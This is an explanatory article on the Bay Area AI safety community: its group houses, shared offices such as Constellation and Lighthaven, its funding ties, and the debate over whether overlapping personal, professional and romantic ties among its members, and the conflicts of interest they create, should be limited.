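# Overlapping Personal, Professional and Residential Ties in the Bay Area AI Safety Scene

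## The people, places and ties that make up the scene

The Bay Area AI safety scene consists of the people in and around Berkeley and San Francisco who work on preventing harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and their friends, partners and housemates. Some do technical research on how to keep AI systems under human control. Others write policy, forecast AI progress, make grants, run events or organise protests. They work for nonprofits, universities and the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many also share houses, date one another, depend on the same few donors and spend their evenings at the same talks and parties.

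People inside and outside the scene disagree about whether this closeness helps the work. Defenders say it brings trust, quick collaboration and company in an unusual career. Critics worry about favouritism, about people overseeing those they live with, and about what a person stands to lose by complaining or leaving.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

Effective altruism, or EA, is one of two movements that supplied many of the scene's first members. It tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its ideas go back to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which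 analyses the effectiveness of charities. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports the movement, lists its main causes today as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Worry about AI falls under catastrophic risk, which Chappell considers the most controversial of the three.

The rationalists formed around LessWrong, a website about clear thinking, and around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky also wrote a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction, which brought in readers who had never thought about AI. One of them, Sonia Joseph, read it at 14 in suburban Massachusetts, went on to Yudkowsky's other writing and to EA, and moved to the Bay Area for AI research after finishing a neuroscience degree in 2019. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences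 of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* (2023) recounts that the circle, which had looked sprawling online, was far more tight-knit in person. Many of its members worked together, invested in one another's companies, lived in communal houses and socialised mainly with each other.

Rationalism and effective altruism have separate origins and different habits, but their memberships overlap. Rationalists often identify as effective altruists, and effective altruists often take up rationalist ideas, according to Engaged Dharma's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a repost of a New York Times report. A Spanish version, Vanguardia's *Un antiguo hotel muestra el auge de la tecnorreligión de Silicon Valley*, adds that the two movements have together put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, research laboratories and think tanks. The main donors include Jaan Tallinn, one of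 the creators of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The labels "effective altruist" and "rationalist" are not reliable guides to who belongs to the scene. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not an effective altruist, although much of his personal and professional circle comes from the movement. Other technology leaders hold rationalist ideas but avoid the name because it has attracted ridicule. Counting only self-described EAs and rationalists would therefore miss many people who share friends, landlords and employers with them.

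Members also disagree on what to do about AI. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic that Dony Christie, a community organiser, held in the autumn of 2026 in a San Francisco park, chosen because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon, from start-ups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups. A protest organiser wanted to stop advanced AI development completely. A researcher at a productivity software company saw safety as an engineering problem, and the protester told her he strongly disagreed. Matthew Khoriaty, who wanted heavy regulation and legal liability for AI companies, had just turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year to take a safety fellowship at a third of the salary.

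### Why Berkeley and San Francisco

In the summer of 2022 ES and Vaidehi, two members of the East Bay EA community, wrote a guide for newcomers that is still the fullest description of the hub by insiders. They attributed the hub to founders' effects, meaning that important early organisations had started there and later ones followed. The early organisations they named were LessWrong, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded), CFAR (the Center for Applied Rationality) and GiveWell.

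A reader corrected them in the comments. He thought only CFAR, of the four, had started in the Bay Area. GiveWell began in New York, MIRI (under an earlier name) probably in Georgia, and LessWrong as a remote collaboration. GiveWell and MIRI had moved to be closer to their funders, so he proposed "funders' effects" as a better name. Another commenter pointed out that Google, OpenAI, Meta, Stanford and UC Berkeley already made the region the likely world centre of AI research, which would be a good reason to put safety organisations there even if none existed yet. A third expected that the hub would have formed even if MIRI hadn't moved.

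These explanations are more compatible than the exchange suggests. The AI industry and its money explain why the scene settled in the Bay Area, but they explain less about why it settled in Berkeley, since Anthropic and OpenAI have their offices in San Francisco. The early nonprofits matter more to that choice, as does the university, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI works on technical safety. In 2022 ES and Vaidehi found the Berkeley community overwhelmingly focused on the long-term future and on AI, with more overlap between EAs and rationalists than in any other EA community. San Francisco had fewer rationalists, more people in ordinary professions and a wider range of causes, though people moved freely between the two cities.

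Housing created many of the other ties. Within a fifteen-minute walk of downtown Berkeley, a private room cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month in 2022, and a place in a shared bedroom cost $900 to $1,200. Sharing a bedroom therefore saved $400 to $900 a month, a large sum for a student or a fellow on a stipend. People generally lived in groups of three to nine, in flats or group houses (homes that unrelated adults share by choice). The East Bay's large old houses make groups of that size practical. Group houses often had rooms free for short stays as well as long ones, which suits a field where many people arrive for a three-month programme and cannot sign a year's lease.

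Shared living in San Francisco predates the AI safety scene. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that young people and outsiders of many kinds have been setting up shared homes there for decades. The shortage of cheap rooms also sustains commercial hacker houses for technology workers. The AI safety group houses added a public function by hosting events for the wider community. Two in Berkeley, the Lodge and the Burrow, held monthly community dinners in 2022, which ES and Vaidehi recommended to newcomers as a way to meet people. That August, the Lodge had no room for guests for the next several weeks. Over the years, one house in San Francisco's Glen Park area was home to more than half of Anthropic's founding team, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's "Weird" Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal profile.

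### Constellation and Lighthaven

The scene's busiest workplace is Constellation, a shared office in downtown Berkeley. In 2022 Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit with a staff of about 30, ran it and gave desks to people from other organisations. These included two research groups, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center, and two funders of such research, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Grantmakers therefore had desks in the same building as people who applied to them for grants. An independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute, now runs the centre.

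Constellation has grown quickly. Its *Site Operations Lead* job advertisement, online in March 2025, mentioned five floors and over 100 people a week. Its *Events Coordinator* advertisement, online in April 2026, put the weekly figure at over 200, from dozens of organisations across nonprofits, universities, industry and government, with hundreds more researchers making shorter visits each year. These are the institute's own numbers, written to attract applicants, but they are the best available guide to its size. Former participants in its programmes have gone on to safety jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the American and British government safety institutes, and METR, which tests AI companies' models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

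Constellation rents out desks and directly funds some members of its network, which it describes as a curated group. It runs the Astra Fellowship, which pairs new researchers with senior advisers; a visiting fellowship for established researchers, which provides housing in Berkeley, travel and weekday meals; an incubator for new organisations; and, since the summer of 2026, the Generator Residency for generalists who are not researchers. Its staff also support the fellowship programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its staff page from December 2026. Its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, has worked at GiveWell, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Such a career is not unusual in a field this size, and it connects one person to a funder, a movement organisation and the office where many grantees work.

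The closeness is partly deliberate. Constellation's recruiters say that because the centre operates all year, unlike a conference, relationships can develop over time and build trust between organisations. An in-house kitchen serves lunch and dinner, and the events staff organise happy hours and retreats as well as research talks.

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on Constellation's building. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, summarised the report and described Constellation as the headquarters of the people who talk most about an AI apocalypse, a network that has influenced Anthropic's internal culture and the public debate on regulation. The influence is plausible, given how many of the network's members have worked at Anthropic. But the evidence doesn't support calling Constellation a headquarters, because the organisations it hosts have their own boards and budgets,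 and people who share a dining room can spread ideas and gossip without anyone giving orders.

Lighthaven, also in Berkeley, is used more for gatherings than for daily office work. It is a gated former hotel that fills much of a city block, with five buildings around a small park. The tallest, Bayes House, is named after the eighteenth-century mathematician whose theorem on updating beliefs the rationalists admire. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, runs the site and rents it out for conferences and residential programmes. MATS, which places aspiring safety researchers with mentors, uses it regularly. Lightcone also used to run an ordinary office. In 2022 about 140 people had access to it and about 40 came in any given week. That office has since closed, and FAR Labs, another Berkeley workspace, now takes members and short-term visitors.

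Outsiders usually get into Lighthaven through someone they know. A friend took the writer Cassie Thornton there on a Monday in September 2026, as a joke about doing anthropology. In *Public hands*, Thornton (2026) described soft-handed people with craft drinks enjoying a world they had made for themselves. Her piece is closer to satire than to reporting, but it shows people using the place casually on a weekday.

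### A day inside it

People on the Generator Residency in the summer of 2026 work at Constellation, alongside people from most of the main safety organisations. They also talk about AI over lunch, which for many is the attraction. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, says in a testimonial for Constellation that every lunch there sparks rich discussion of AI's future. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, credits conversations in the building with shaping his views on which research matters most, and says on Constellation's research page that the network he found there has been valuable for his career.

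There is usually an event to go to in the evening, such as a seminar, a happy hour or something more unusual. One Friday in the spring of 2026, at a large Berkeley event space popular with the scene, people who make videos about romance novels and tech tips took advice on how to explain AI catastrophe to the public. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, came on stage on inline skates, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Workshops for mid-career professionals considering joining the field also tend to include a social hour. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes one held in Berkeley in September 2026 that combined expert talks and one-to-one meetings with a community mixer.

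The resident then goes home to housemates who also work on AI, and may spend the weekend with friends from the same field. Living this way is optional, and many people who do it are glad of it. But over a few months, most of a person's working and social life can come to depend on the same few hundred people, and some residents that summer found it hard to stop thinking about AI.

### Overlapping ties and network closure

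Two people have an overlapping tie, which sociologists call a multiplex tie, when they are connected in more than one way, such as being both colleagues and housemates. Sociologists use the term network closure for the degree to which a person's contacts also know one another.

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ella all work for one small nonprofit. Five people make ten pairs, and at this stage each pair has a single relation, that of colleagues. Ana, Ben and Chloe then rent a house together, and later Ana and Ben become a couple. No new person has entered the picture, but the ten pairs now look like this:

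| Pair | Relations | Number of relations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Colleagues, housemates, partners | 3 |
| Ana and Chloe | Colleagues, housemates | 2 |
| Ben and Chloe | Colleagues, housemates | 2 |
| The seven pairs that include Dev or Ella | Colleagues | 1 |

Three of the ten pairs now have overlapping ties. Chloe's position is more awkward than her own ties to Ana and Ben suggest, because a quarrel between the couple would affect her both at work and at home. Changing jobs might not simplify things either. If Ben leaves for a foundation that funds the nonprofit, he may have to judge his four former colleagues' grants while still living with two of them and dating one.

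Closure is a separate measure, calculated for each person as the share of pairs among their contacts who know each other. Ana's four colleagues form six pairs, and all six know each other, so her closure within this group is 100%. Adding her sister and an old school friend, who know each other but have never met anyone from her work, gives her six contacts and fifteen pairs. Seven of those pairs know each other (the six at work, plus the sister and the friend), so her closure falls to 47%. If she then loses touch with her sister and the friend, it returns to 100%, and she has no one left to ask who doesn't already know Ben.

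High closure makes information travel fast, which is useful for research ideas and well-founded warnings about people but harmful when a rumour is false. It also means that five friends who agree with Ana may all have heard the opinion in the same conversation.

### How many people, and where the scene ends

Nobody has counted the scene's members or measured what share of them live with or date other members, or work for an organisation that a friend helps to fund. The available figures are narrower. Constellation's figure of 200 people a week covers one building. More than three times as many people had access to the old Lightcone office as came in a typical week, so weekly attendance can be far below membership. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, but protests attract outsiders and plenty of insiders stay away. Several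 hundred regular members seems a safe minimum for the whole scene, but any upper figure would be a guess.

The sources give only impressions of how people in the scene live and date. ES and Vaidehi wrote that people "generally" lived in shared homes and that "many" were polyamorous, meaning they had several romantic relationships at once with everyone's knowledge. Bloomberg Businessweek also used "many" for communal living, and "sometimes" for webs of polyamorous relationships. ES and Vaidehi knew the community well, but they were writing a guide for newcomers who needed a room, so their description naturally fits young people and recent arrivals better than married researchers with children and mortgages. They also described the community as very white and male, even by EA standards, which they attributed partly to its focus on technical work. Transformer's reporter had much the same impression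 of the crowd at the 2026 protest.

The scene is much smaller than the AI industry as a whole. Most employees of AI companies build or sell products, and many have never been to Lighthaven or lived in a group house. Even people who work on safety may not belong to the scene, since a person can do that job at OpenAI and go home every evening to people who have nothing to do with AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, is a borderline case. He had spent his early adulthood among rationalists in London, but in San Francisco, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he was not a major player in the "tightknit community" of safety advocates who met at happy hours across the city. He decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of that community for advice.

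## The case for living, working and dating in one circle

*In (mild) defence of the social/professional overlap in EA* (Amber Dawn, 2023) is one of the most detailed defences of closeness by someone who lives that way. It appeared in February 2023 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, when EAs were under heavy criticism. Time magazine had described misogynistic and abusive behaviour in the movement, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed three months earlier. Some critics blamed both on the mixing of work and social life. Amber Dawn replied that the critics had a point but were leaving out the benefits.

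She wrote as an insider, though not from Berkeley. She was a freelancer in London with mostly EA clients, some of whom she knew socially, and she was dating two other EAs. She thinks the benefits of closeness outweigh its costs, and that people who want to dismantle it should first find out what depends on it. She also thinks discouraging consensual relationships would be wrong even if the costs turned out to be larger than the benefits.

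### Shared values and shared work

Amber Dawn points out that EAs freely choose to date and live with one another because they are alike. She would expect a random EA to be altruistic, curious about unusual ideas and careful in thinking about them. Other people have these traits too, but they are more common at an EA gathering, so someone who values them will find more possible friends and partners there than in a random crowd. The argument seems especially strong for AI safety, where people may have changed career and city because of a worry that their old friends find strange. But it doesn't explain why anyone needs to date within their own organisation or chain of funding. Amber Dawn's example of a harmless match is a young AI safety researcher and a young animal-welfare worker who meet in a university group.

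Friends also affect which careers seem normal. *Thoughts on building a community beyond professional affiliation*, another EA Forum post, imagines a life with less involvement in EA and suggests that the cause would probably have been social, not intellectual: friends would have admired other paths. The post gives the example of working to help shrimp, which puzzles most people but not other EAs. Friends' support matters for anyone working on a problem that the public doesn't take seriously, although it can also keep people in a mistaken career. The post accepts the danger of groupthink but replies that people who leave one community pick up the biases of another. This is a fair answer to anyone who hopes for complete independence, but it doesn't justify drawing all one's friends from a single group, and the post favours belonging to several.

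Enthusiasm for shared housing has outlasted the scandals. In *The EA case for an EA Group House*, Jen baik (2026), who had founded two houses herself, drew on her experience in New York and San Francisco to urge others to start their own. A commenter on the post called three years in such a home life-changing and wondered why more people don't try to live with friends they respect. Another commenter, who had lived in an all-rationalist house, found that EA topics came up fairly rarely, so sharing a home need not mean constantly talking about work.

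Amber Dawn argues for working with friends partly because people spend so much time at work. Ordinary employers pay for team-building exercises because colleagues who like and trust one another are happier and get more done. People who already work with friends get the same benefit free. She says she trusts clients more when they are friends, is more honest with them and feels especially motivated to do good work for them. She also recalls a friend who didn't much like something she had written, which was perhaps more awkward because they were friends. This is one freelancer's experience, and most of it concerns friendship. One reader objected that living with or dating a colleague is much riskier than a team-building exercise.

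She guesses that a medieval peasant had no separate sets of colleagues and friends, but farmed with family and brought in the harvest with the same neighbours they drank with, prayed with and married. In most of the good futures she can imagine, small groups of people who have chosen one another also spend most of their time together. According to Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, which mentions a shared spreadsheet tracking 50 group houses, leaders of such houses believe that modern surroundings are hostile to community and that the single-family home is too narrow an ideal. Amber Dawn admits that a common arrangement isn't necessarily a good one. The history weakens the charge that overlapping ties are bizarre, but villagers had little choice of neighbours and few ways out, so their example is little evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

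### How closure makes trust cheap

Amber Dawn says that friends trust one another, but she does not explain why that trust should be well placed. The sociologist James Coleman offered an explanation in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988). He argued that relationships can be a resource, like money or skills, and that network closure makes some relationships more valuable.

His reasoning starts with a person, A, who deals with both B and C and treats them badly. If B and C don't know each other, each has to confront A alone and may not be strong enough to succeed. A can carry on without getting a bad reputation, because B and C never tell each other what happened. If B and C do know each other, they can act against A together, or one can reward the other for confronting A. A can foresee this and has a reason to behave well from the start. B and C can then trust A without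 paying for lawyers, insurance or supervision.

Trust of this kind makes people more willing to help. Coleman compares a favour to a credit slip, because the person who does it gains a claim on the other's help later. In a group where people reliably repay favours, many such slips are outstanding, so members can draw on one another's time and knowledge. Overlapping ties extend this, because people can use one relationship for the purposes of another. A researcher might ask a housemate to read a draft, or hear about an unpublished result from a neighbour. Coleman also thought that small, dedicated, inward-looking groups help young social movements grow, since members reward one another for putting the common cause before their own interests, a description many EAs would recognise.

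Coleman's statistics concern American pupils who drop out of high school, and his examples from working life are only illustrations, so his paper offers less evidence for close-knit workplaces than its fame might suggest. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt reviewed a wider body of research and concluded that, with some exceptions, people benefit more from brokerage (connecting groups that otherwise have little contact) than from closure. If that holds for AI safety, a tight circle in Berkeley may help its members rely on one another's word, but a researcher with friends in government or another science gains more from each new acquaintance.

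### How reputation replaces contracts in the diamond trade

Coleman's best-known illustration is the wholesale diamond market in New York. A merchant would let another merchant examine a bag of stones in private, with no insurance against theft or substitution, even when the stones were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The merchants were Jewish and often related by marriage, lived in the same part of Brooklyn, and attended the same synagogues. A merchant who stole would have lost his family, religious community and livelihood all at once.

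In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein (1992) examined how the system worked in practice. It centred on the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Applicants needed two years in the industry. The club displayed each applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object, then put new members on probation for two years.

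Dealers made a binding deal with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, Hebrew for luck and blessing. The buyer commonly took the stone at once and paid 30 or 60 days later, so the seller was also making a loan. Courts protected these loans poorly, because a case in New York could take up to three years and judges were reluctant to compensate a dealer for profits he might have earned with the missing money.

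Members therefore agreed to take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who had to decide within ten days of a hearing. About 150 disputes a year reached the club, and 80 to 85% settled before arbitration. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the matter secret. If the loser had not paid after ten working days, the club posted the loser's photograph and the judgment in its rooms and informed every other diamond exchange in a worldwide federation of twenty. Few people would then give that dealer credit, which made it very hard to trade.

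Bernstein uses the term "reputation bond" for the future profit a dealer would lose after a breach, minus whatever the dealer could earn instead. Suppose a dealer makes $60,000 a year and discounts future income at 10%. That income, if permanent, is worth $600,000 today, so a dealer with no other way to earn a living would be foolish to steal a $100,000 stone. But if the dealer could make $55,000 in another trade, the theft would cost only $5,000 a year, which is worth $50,000 today, half the value of the stone.

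The example matters for AI safety because many people in the scene could earn more outside it, as Matthew Khoriaty could have done at Amazon. Such a person's bond may be worth nothing in money. But if they cheated, they would lose the work they believe in, their friends, perhaps their home or partner, and the good opinion of people they admire. If reputation keeps people in the scene honest, it probably does so in large part through personal ties. This makes closeness useful as well as pleasant, but the system relies on people having a lot to lose.

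### When reputation fails

All of this depends on bad news spreading. *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (Majewski and Giardini, 2025) notes that many studies of reputation assume gossip spreads almost perfectly, or as if it were broadcast. Real gossip depends on people who may have reasons to keep quiet, and a housemate, partner or grantee of the person at fault has several. Gossip's effect on a group also depends on how far it spreads. In the mathematical model in *The effect of gossip on social networks* (Shaw, Tsvetkova and Daneshvar, 2010), gossip strengthens the tie between the two people who share it and weakens both their ties to the person they discuss. It breaks up groups of three if it stays inside them, but strengthens large, dense clusters if it spreads through them, though a stronger cluster doesn't show that the gossip was true.

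Diamond dealers can detect a default more easily than most professions can detect cheating, because a known sum was due on a known day. Where cheating is harder to see, they don't rely on reputation alone. A broker could tell a seller that the buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and keep the difference. Buyers therefore put the stone in an envelope, write their terms on it and sign across the seal. Dealers also sell the largest stones mostly at public auction, partly because the temptation to cheat would otherwise be too great. Favouritism in hiring or grantmaking is more like the broker's lie than an unpaid debt, because an applicant who loses a job to the manager's friend rarely sees the other application and so has nothing to report.

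False accusations need a remedy too. In one case Bernstein reports, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it and apologised. By then the accusation had spread through the club. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise in public and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. No single body in the AI safety scene has such authority over all its employers, houses and funders.

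Coleman's reasoning also requires that B and C be able to hurt A. This is plausible among dealers who can each refuse to trade with a cheat, but less so when A controls the money or jobs that B and C need. Coleman describes the patriarch, or "godfather", who is owed so many debts of gratitude that he can call them in whenever he wants something done. A senior grantmaker with many grateful grantees could be in a similar position without ever asking for a favour. Closure would then let the grantees compare notes about the grantmaker, but they would have little reason to act on what they learned.

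Powerful members can even use exclusion against a critic. In the early 1980s the Diamond Dealers Club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for telling the press that its members would sell to the devil. Bernstein says the real reason was that Rapaport published a price list the club opposed. Rapaport fought the expulsion in court, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating the club, and the club eventually took him back and later made him an arbitrator. Bernstein thinks the expulsion failed because Rapaport had not broken any contracts, so dealers had no commercial reason to avoid him. Rapaport also had a product that the trade wanted, and a junior researcher with an unwelcome opinion may have nothing comparable to offer.

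Amber Dawn agrees that power causes the worst problems, and suggests flatter organisations to reduce them. Jamie Bernardi replies with the worry that people would only pretend the hierarchy had gone, and prefers to make it explicit. Amber Dawn answers that informal status would survive either way, but that removing formal power would close off one avenue for abuse. That may be true inside a small organisation, but flatter organisations do little about the power of a donor on whom several of them depend.

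### The autonomy argument

Amber Dawn's other main argument is that any measure to reduce overlapping ties can work only if some people refrain from dating, befriending or living with someone they would otherwise have chosen. This argument does not depend on whether closeness makes anyone more productive. Supporters of gentle norms and nudges stress that nobody would face punishment, but she argues that people still lose these relationships if the norm succeeds. She compares this with a stigma against a helpful drug, which is milder than a prison sentence, but someone who goes without the drug because of it misses the same benefit.

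This is a good argument that soft pressure has downsides, but a weaker one against all such pressure, because it assumes that the relationships are harmless. An assessment of a norm against managers dating subordinates should count both the loss to the couple and the possible benefit to a colleague who would otherwise compete with the manager's partner for promotion.

Another reader replied that a community can't do without norms, since its existing habits already act as norms. Young people interested in AI safety already hear that they should go to Berkeley, and some receive money to do so. Once there, they will probably be invited to live in a large group house. Amber Dawn called the point fair and distinguished what most people do from what they expect of others. She conceded that common behavior can turn into an expectation, and mentioned people in the Bay Area who had felt pressure to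 be polyamorous simply because so many others were. She objects to people setting norms from above, and says those who want less overlap should live that way themselves and not tell others what to do. However, a newcomer who needs a room and a job has less freedom to set an example than someone who has both.

Amber Dawn responded to a further objection, that EA exists to improve the world, not to make its members happy. She accepted that what pleases the community could harm the world. But she thought that people will never feel secure if they expect others to shun them whenever their private lives stop looking useful, and that a movement needs members who feel secure. This argument is practical as well as moral, and it counts against any scheme that would subject friendships to regular review.

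Even so, people can have a right to choose their partners without having a right to keep a job that conflicts with that choice. Amber Dawn comes close to saying this. If a manager and a subordinate fell in love, she would congratulate them and find the subordinate another manager, because love is harder to replace than a reporting line. She said only that they "probably" shouldn't keep the old arrangement, and several readers wanted firmer limits tied to particular roles. But her reasoning already separates the relationship, which she wants to protect, from the manager's authority over the subordinate, which someone else can take over.

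### What the defence concedes

Amber Dawn lists three drawbacks before she begins her defence, and would support efforts to reduce all of them. One is that overlapping ties create conflicts of interest. She expects more of these where polyamory is common, simply because there are more relationships. In reply to a reader worried about the concentration of money in EA, she suggested that someone from a different hub should always assess a grant proposal.

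People who work in the field but don't belong to the social circle may also miss opportunities. She saw a tacit admission of this in a campaign encouraging EAs elsewhere to spend time in the Bay Area. She thought inviting visitors helped, but she would have preferred organisations in the hubs to be less cliquish and more willing to hire outsiders, including people who don't consider themselves EAs.

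The last is that a person whose friends, partner, home and job all come from one community will find it hard to imagine leaving, and so hard to think clearly about whether its ideas are right, as she herself had found. This drawback is hard to separate from the benefits Coleman and Bernstein describe, because the prospect of losing everything at once also deters a diamond dealer from stealing. Outside friends and savings would make it easier for an honest dissenter to leave the AI safety scene, but they would also make exclusion less of a threat to someone who had behaved badly.

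## The case for limits on overlapping ties

The mildest limits allow friendships and romances but restrict what people in certain jobs may do when they have them. The strictest would have people keep their home, friends or love life outside the field. Jack Lewars, who ran the charity One for the World, told Amber Dawn that he knew of no one who held the position she was arguing against, a ban on relationships. He wanted clear rules about what an employer would do once a relationship had begun.

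### Limits that come with a role

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who gave away much of his pay from a technology job, answered Amber Dawn with a list of ordinary restrictions. Companies tell managers not to date the people who report to them, universities tell professors not to date their students, and charities tell fundraising staff not to date major donors. Someone in one of these positions who falls in love can still choose the relationship, but has to give up or change the position. Another commenter, Jason, thought "punishment" was too loaded a word for this. Nobody would accuse a charity of punishing its fundraisers with a rule about donors, since taking on any role rules out some others.

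When a manager and a subordinate start dating, Amber Dawn would usually have them keep the relationship and change the job. Kaufman replied that the manager may have abused power while the couple were getting together, which a new reporting line would not address. He would be very surprised if a dean congratulated a professor who had started dating a student. He added that people who are dating casually may care more about their jobs than about each other. He agreed with her that such rules prevent some good relationships, and asked both sides to consider the downsides they preferred to ignore.

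Two weeks later, in *Consent Isn't Always Enough* (2023), Kaufman disputed the view that sex between consenting adults is nobody else's business. He imagined a foundation's grantmaker sleeping with someone who runs an organisation the foundation might fund. He argued that even if both understand power, communicate well and have the best intentions, their relationship can harm other people. Other grantees may feel pressure to sleep with grantmakers, and may hide their reluctance so well that the grantmaker sees only enthusiasm. The foundation's donors can reasonably wonder whether affection or a bargain influenced the grant. And once a field accepts such relationships, people who want sex from applicants have a reason to become grantmakers.

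This argument is strong because it holds even if nearly everything the defenders say about the couple is true. Two people can consent to risks to themselves, but not on behalf of a rival applicant who doesn't know they are together. The argument applies only where one partner holds power that outsiders depend on, so it is no reason to object to two students who meet at a university group.

The remedy depends on the size of the institution. A university can forbid relationships between professors and students, so that students can trust professors to take a purely academic interest in them. A large funder can require its staff to disclose a relationship and pass the partner's application to a colleague. A small funder with only one grantmaker in an area has no colleague to take the application. It can refuse to fund the partner's organisation, lose the grantmaker, or ask the grantmaker to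 end the relationship, and Kaufman thinks all three options have significant downsides.

### When the organisation has five people

Lewars described the same difficulty inside a workplace. Suppose the chief executive of a five-person organisation is dating a junior employee, and they follow Amber Dawn's advice and find the employee a new manager. The chief executive still reviews the new manager's work. Even if the chief executive says nothing, the new manager can see that a harsh assessment of the employee would mean criticising the boss's partner while depending on the boss for a pay rise.

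Choosing a different colleague doesn't help, because everyone else on the staff also answers to the chief executive. Recusal, or stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, works only if someone else has the authority to decide and nothing to fear from the person who stepped out. A company of 5,000 can probably find such a person in another division, but an organisation of five has to look outside its staff, perhaps to a board member, who may know little about a junior employee's work. The other employees may want the same promotion and have little reason to trust the outcome.

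Small organisations could draw the opposite conclusion from this example. A commenter called quinn pointed out that many of them would find it extremely difficult or impossible to move people around, and one that loses a key researcher over a romance may not recover. But a conflict that is hard to fix is still just as serious. If nobody else can take over the chief executive's authority, either the couple must give up the relationship or one of the jobs, or their colleagues must put up with unfair treatment. It would be odd to assume that the burden should fall on the colleagues.

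Lewars therefore wanted every EA organisation to adopt a written policy before anyone needed it. Staff would promptly disclose a relationship with anyone at work or closely connected with it, and would take no part in decisions about their partner's hiring, pay, promotion, discipline or funding. They could not proposition people during working hours, and harmful behaviour outside work could have consequences at work. Lewars thinks such a policy supports consent, because people would know the possible drawbacks of a relationship before starting one.

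Another commenter noticed that rules about romance leave out friendship. Colleagues would still form factions, do favours for old friends and feel that their careers depended on a mentor. Keeping a register of friendships would be impractical, but an employer can ask people to stay out of decisions about a close friend or housemate, as they would for a partner.

### Advice for people with power

Formal policies deal with obvious power, such as a manager's over an employee. In 2022 Julia Wise, a contact person for EAs at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote a guide to less obvious kinds. The Centre's *Our writing & resources* still listed it in September 2025. Wise and Kaufman, both prominent supporters of limits by role, are married. Kaufman disclosed her job at the end of his essay and said he hadn't consulted her about the essay.

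Wise's guide is for the person with more power, who may not feel powerful. Someone who sits on a board, knows the right employers or decides who may enter an office has influence without being anyone's boss. Wise describes a senior EA who hugged people at work and took a long time to realise that a junior colleague probably disliked it but hadn't felt able to refuse. Junior people often feel that every lunch with senior people is a job interview, and Wise thinks they are often right.

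Power also shifts as people change jobs. Two colleagues Wise knew considered a casual hookup but decided against it, and were relieved they had when one later became the other's manager. A couple who start as equals may develop a conflict of interest years later, when ending the relationship would hurt far more.

Wise suggests that EA couples discuss early on what they would do if one applied to the other's employer for money, take things slowly and ask someone they trust to watch for problems. She doesn't tell EAs to stop dating one another, but she says people who run organisations or make grants might decide not to start relationships with other EAs. She once advised two people who were considering a relationship, one of whom worked for a main funder of the other's field. The funder's policy was that the senior partner would step out of any decision, and Wise offered to help the junior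 partner look for money elsewhere.

Wise, Darnell and Low (2026), in *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture*, take a similar approach. They offer local group organisers codes of conduct, guidance on appointing a contact person, and confidential help, but add that they aren't there to tell organisers what to do. Advice can cover parties and friendships that an employer couldn't police. But it relies on powerful people noticing their own power, and those most confident that a relationship won't cause trouble may be the least likely to follow it.

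### How much risk is too much?

Rockwell (2023), in *An Incomplete List of Things I Think EAs Probably Shouldn't Do*, proposed limits that went beyond managers and grantmakers. She urged EAs to avoid, or at least think hard about, living with or dating any colleague, funder or grantee. Her list also included dating a funder's partner and living for long in employer-provided housing. She guessed that most of these arrangements are fine nine times in ten, but so harmful the tenth time that they may not be worth it.

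On those figures, an arrangement is worthwhile only if the benefit of a good outcome is more than a ninth of the harm of a bad one. Suppose a bad outcome does 90 units of harm in total. A pleasant house share worth 5 units isn't worth the risk, because nine good outcomes would add only 45 units for each bad one. A happy marriage worth 50 units is, because nine would add 450. A reader made a similar point in 2025, replying that good outcomes can be extremely valuable, not merely tolerable. That is fair, but the couple receive most of the benefit, while colleagues who had no say bear part of the harm.

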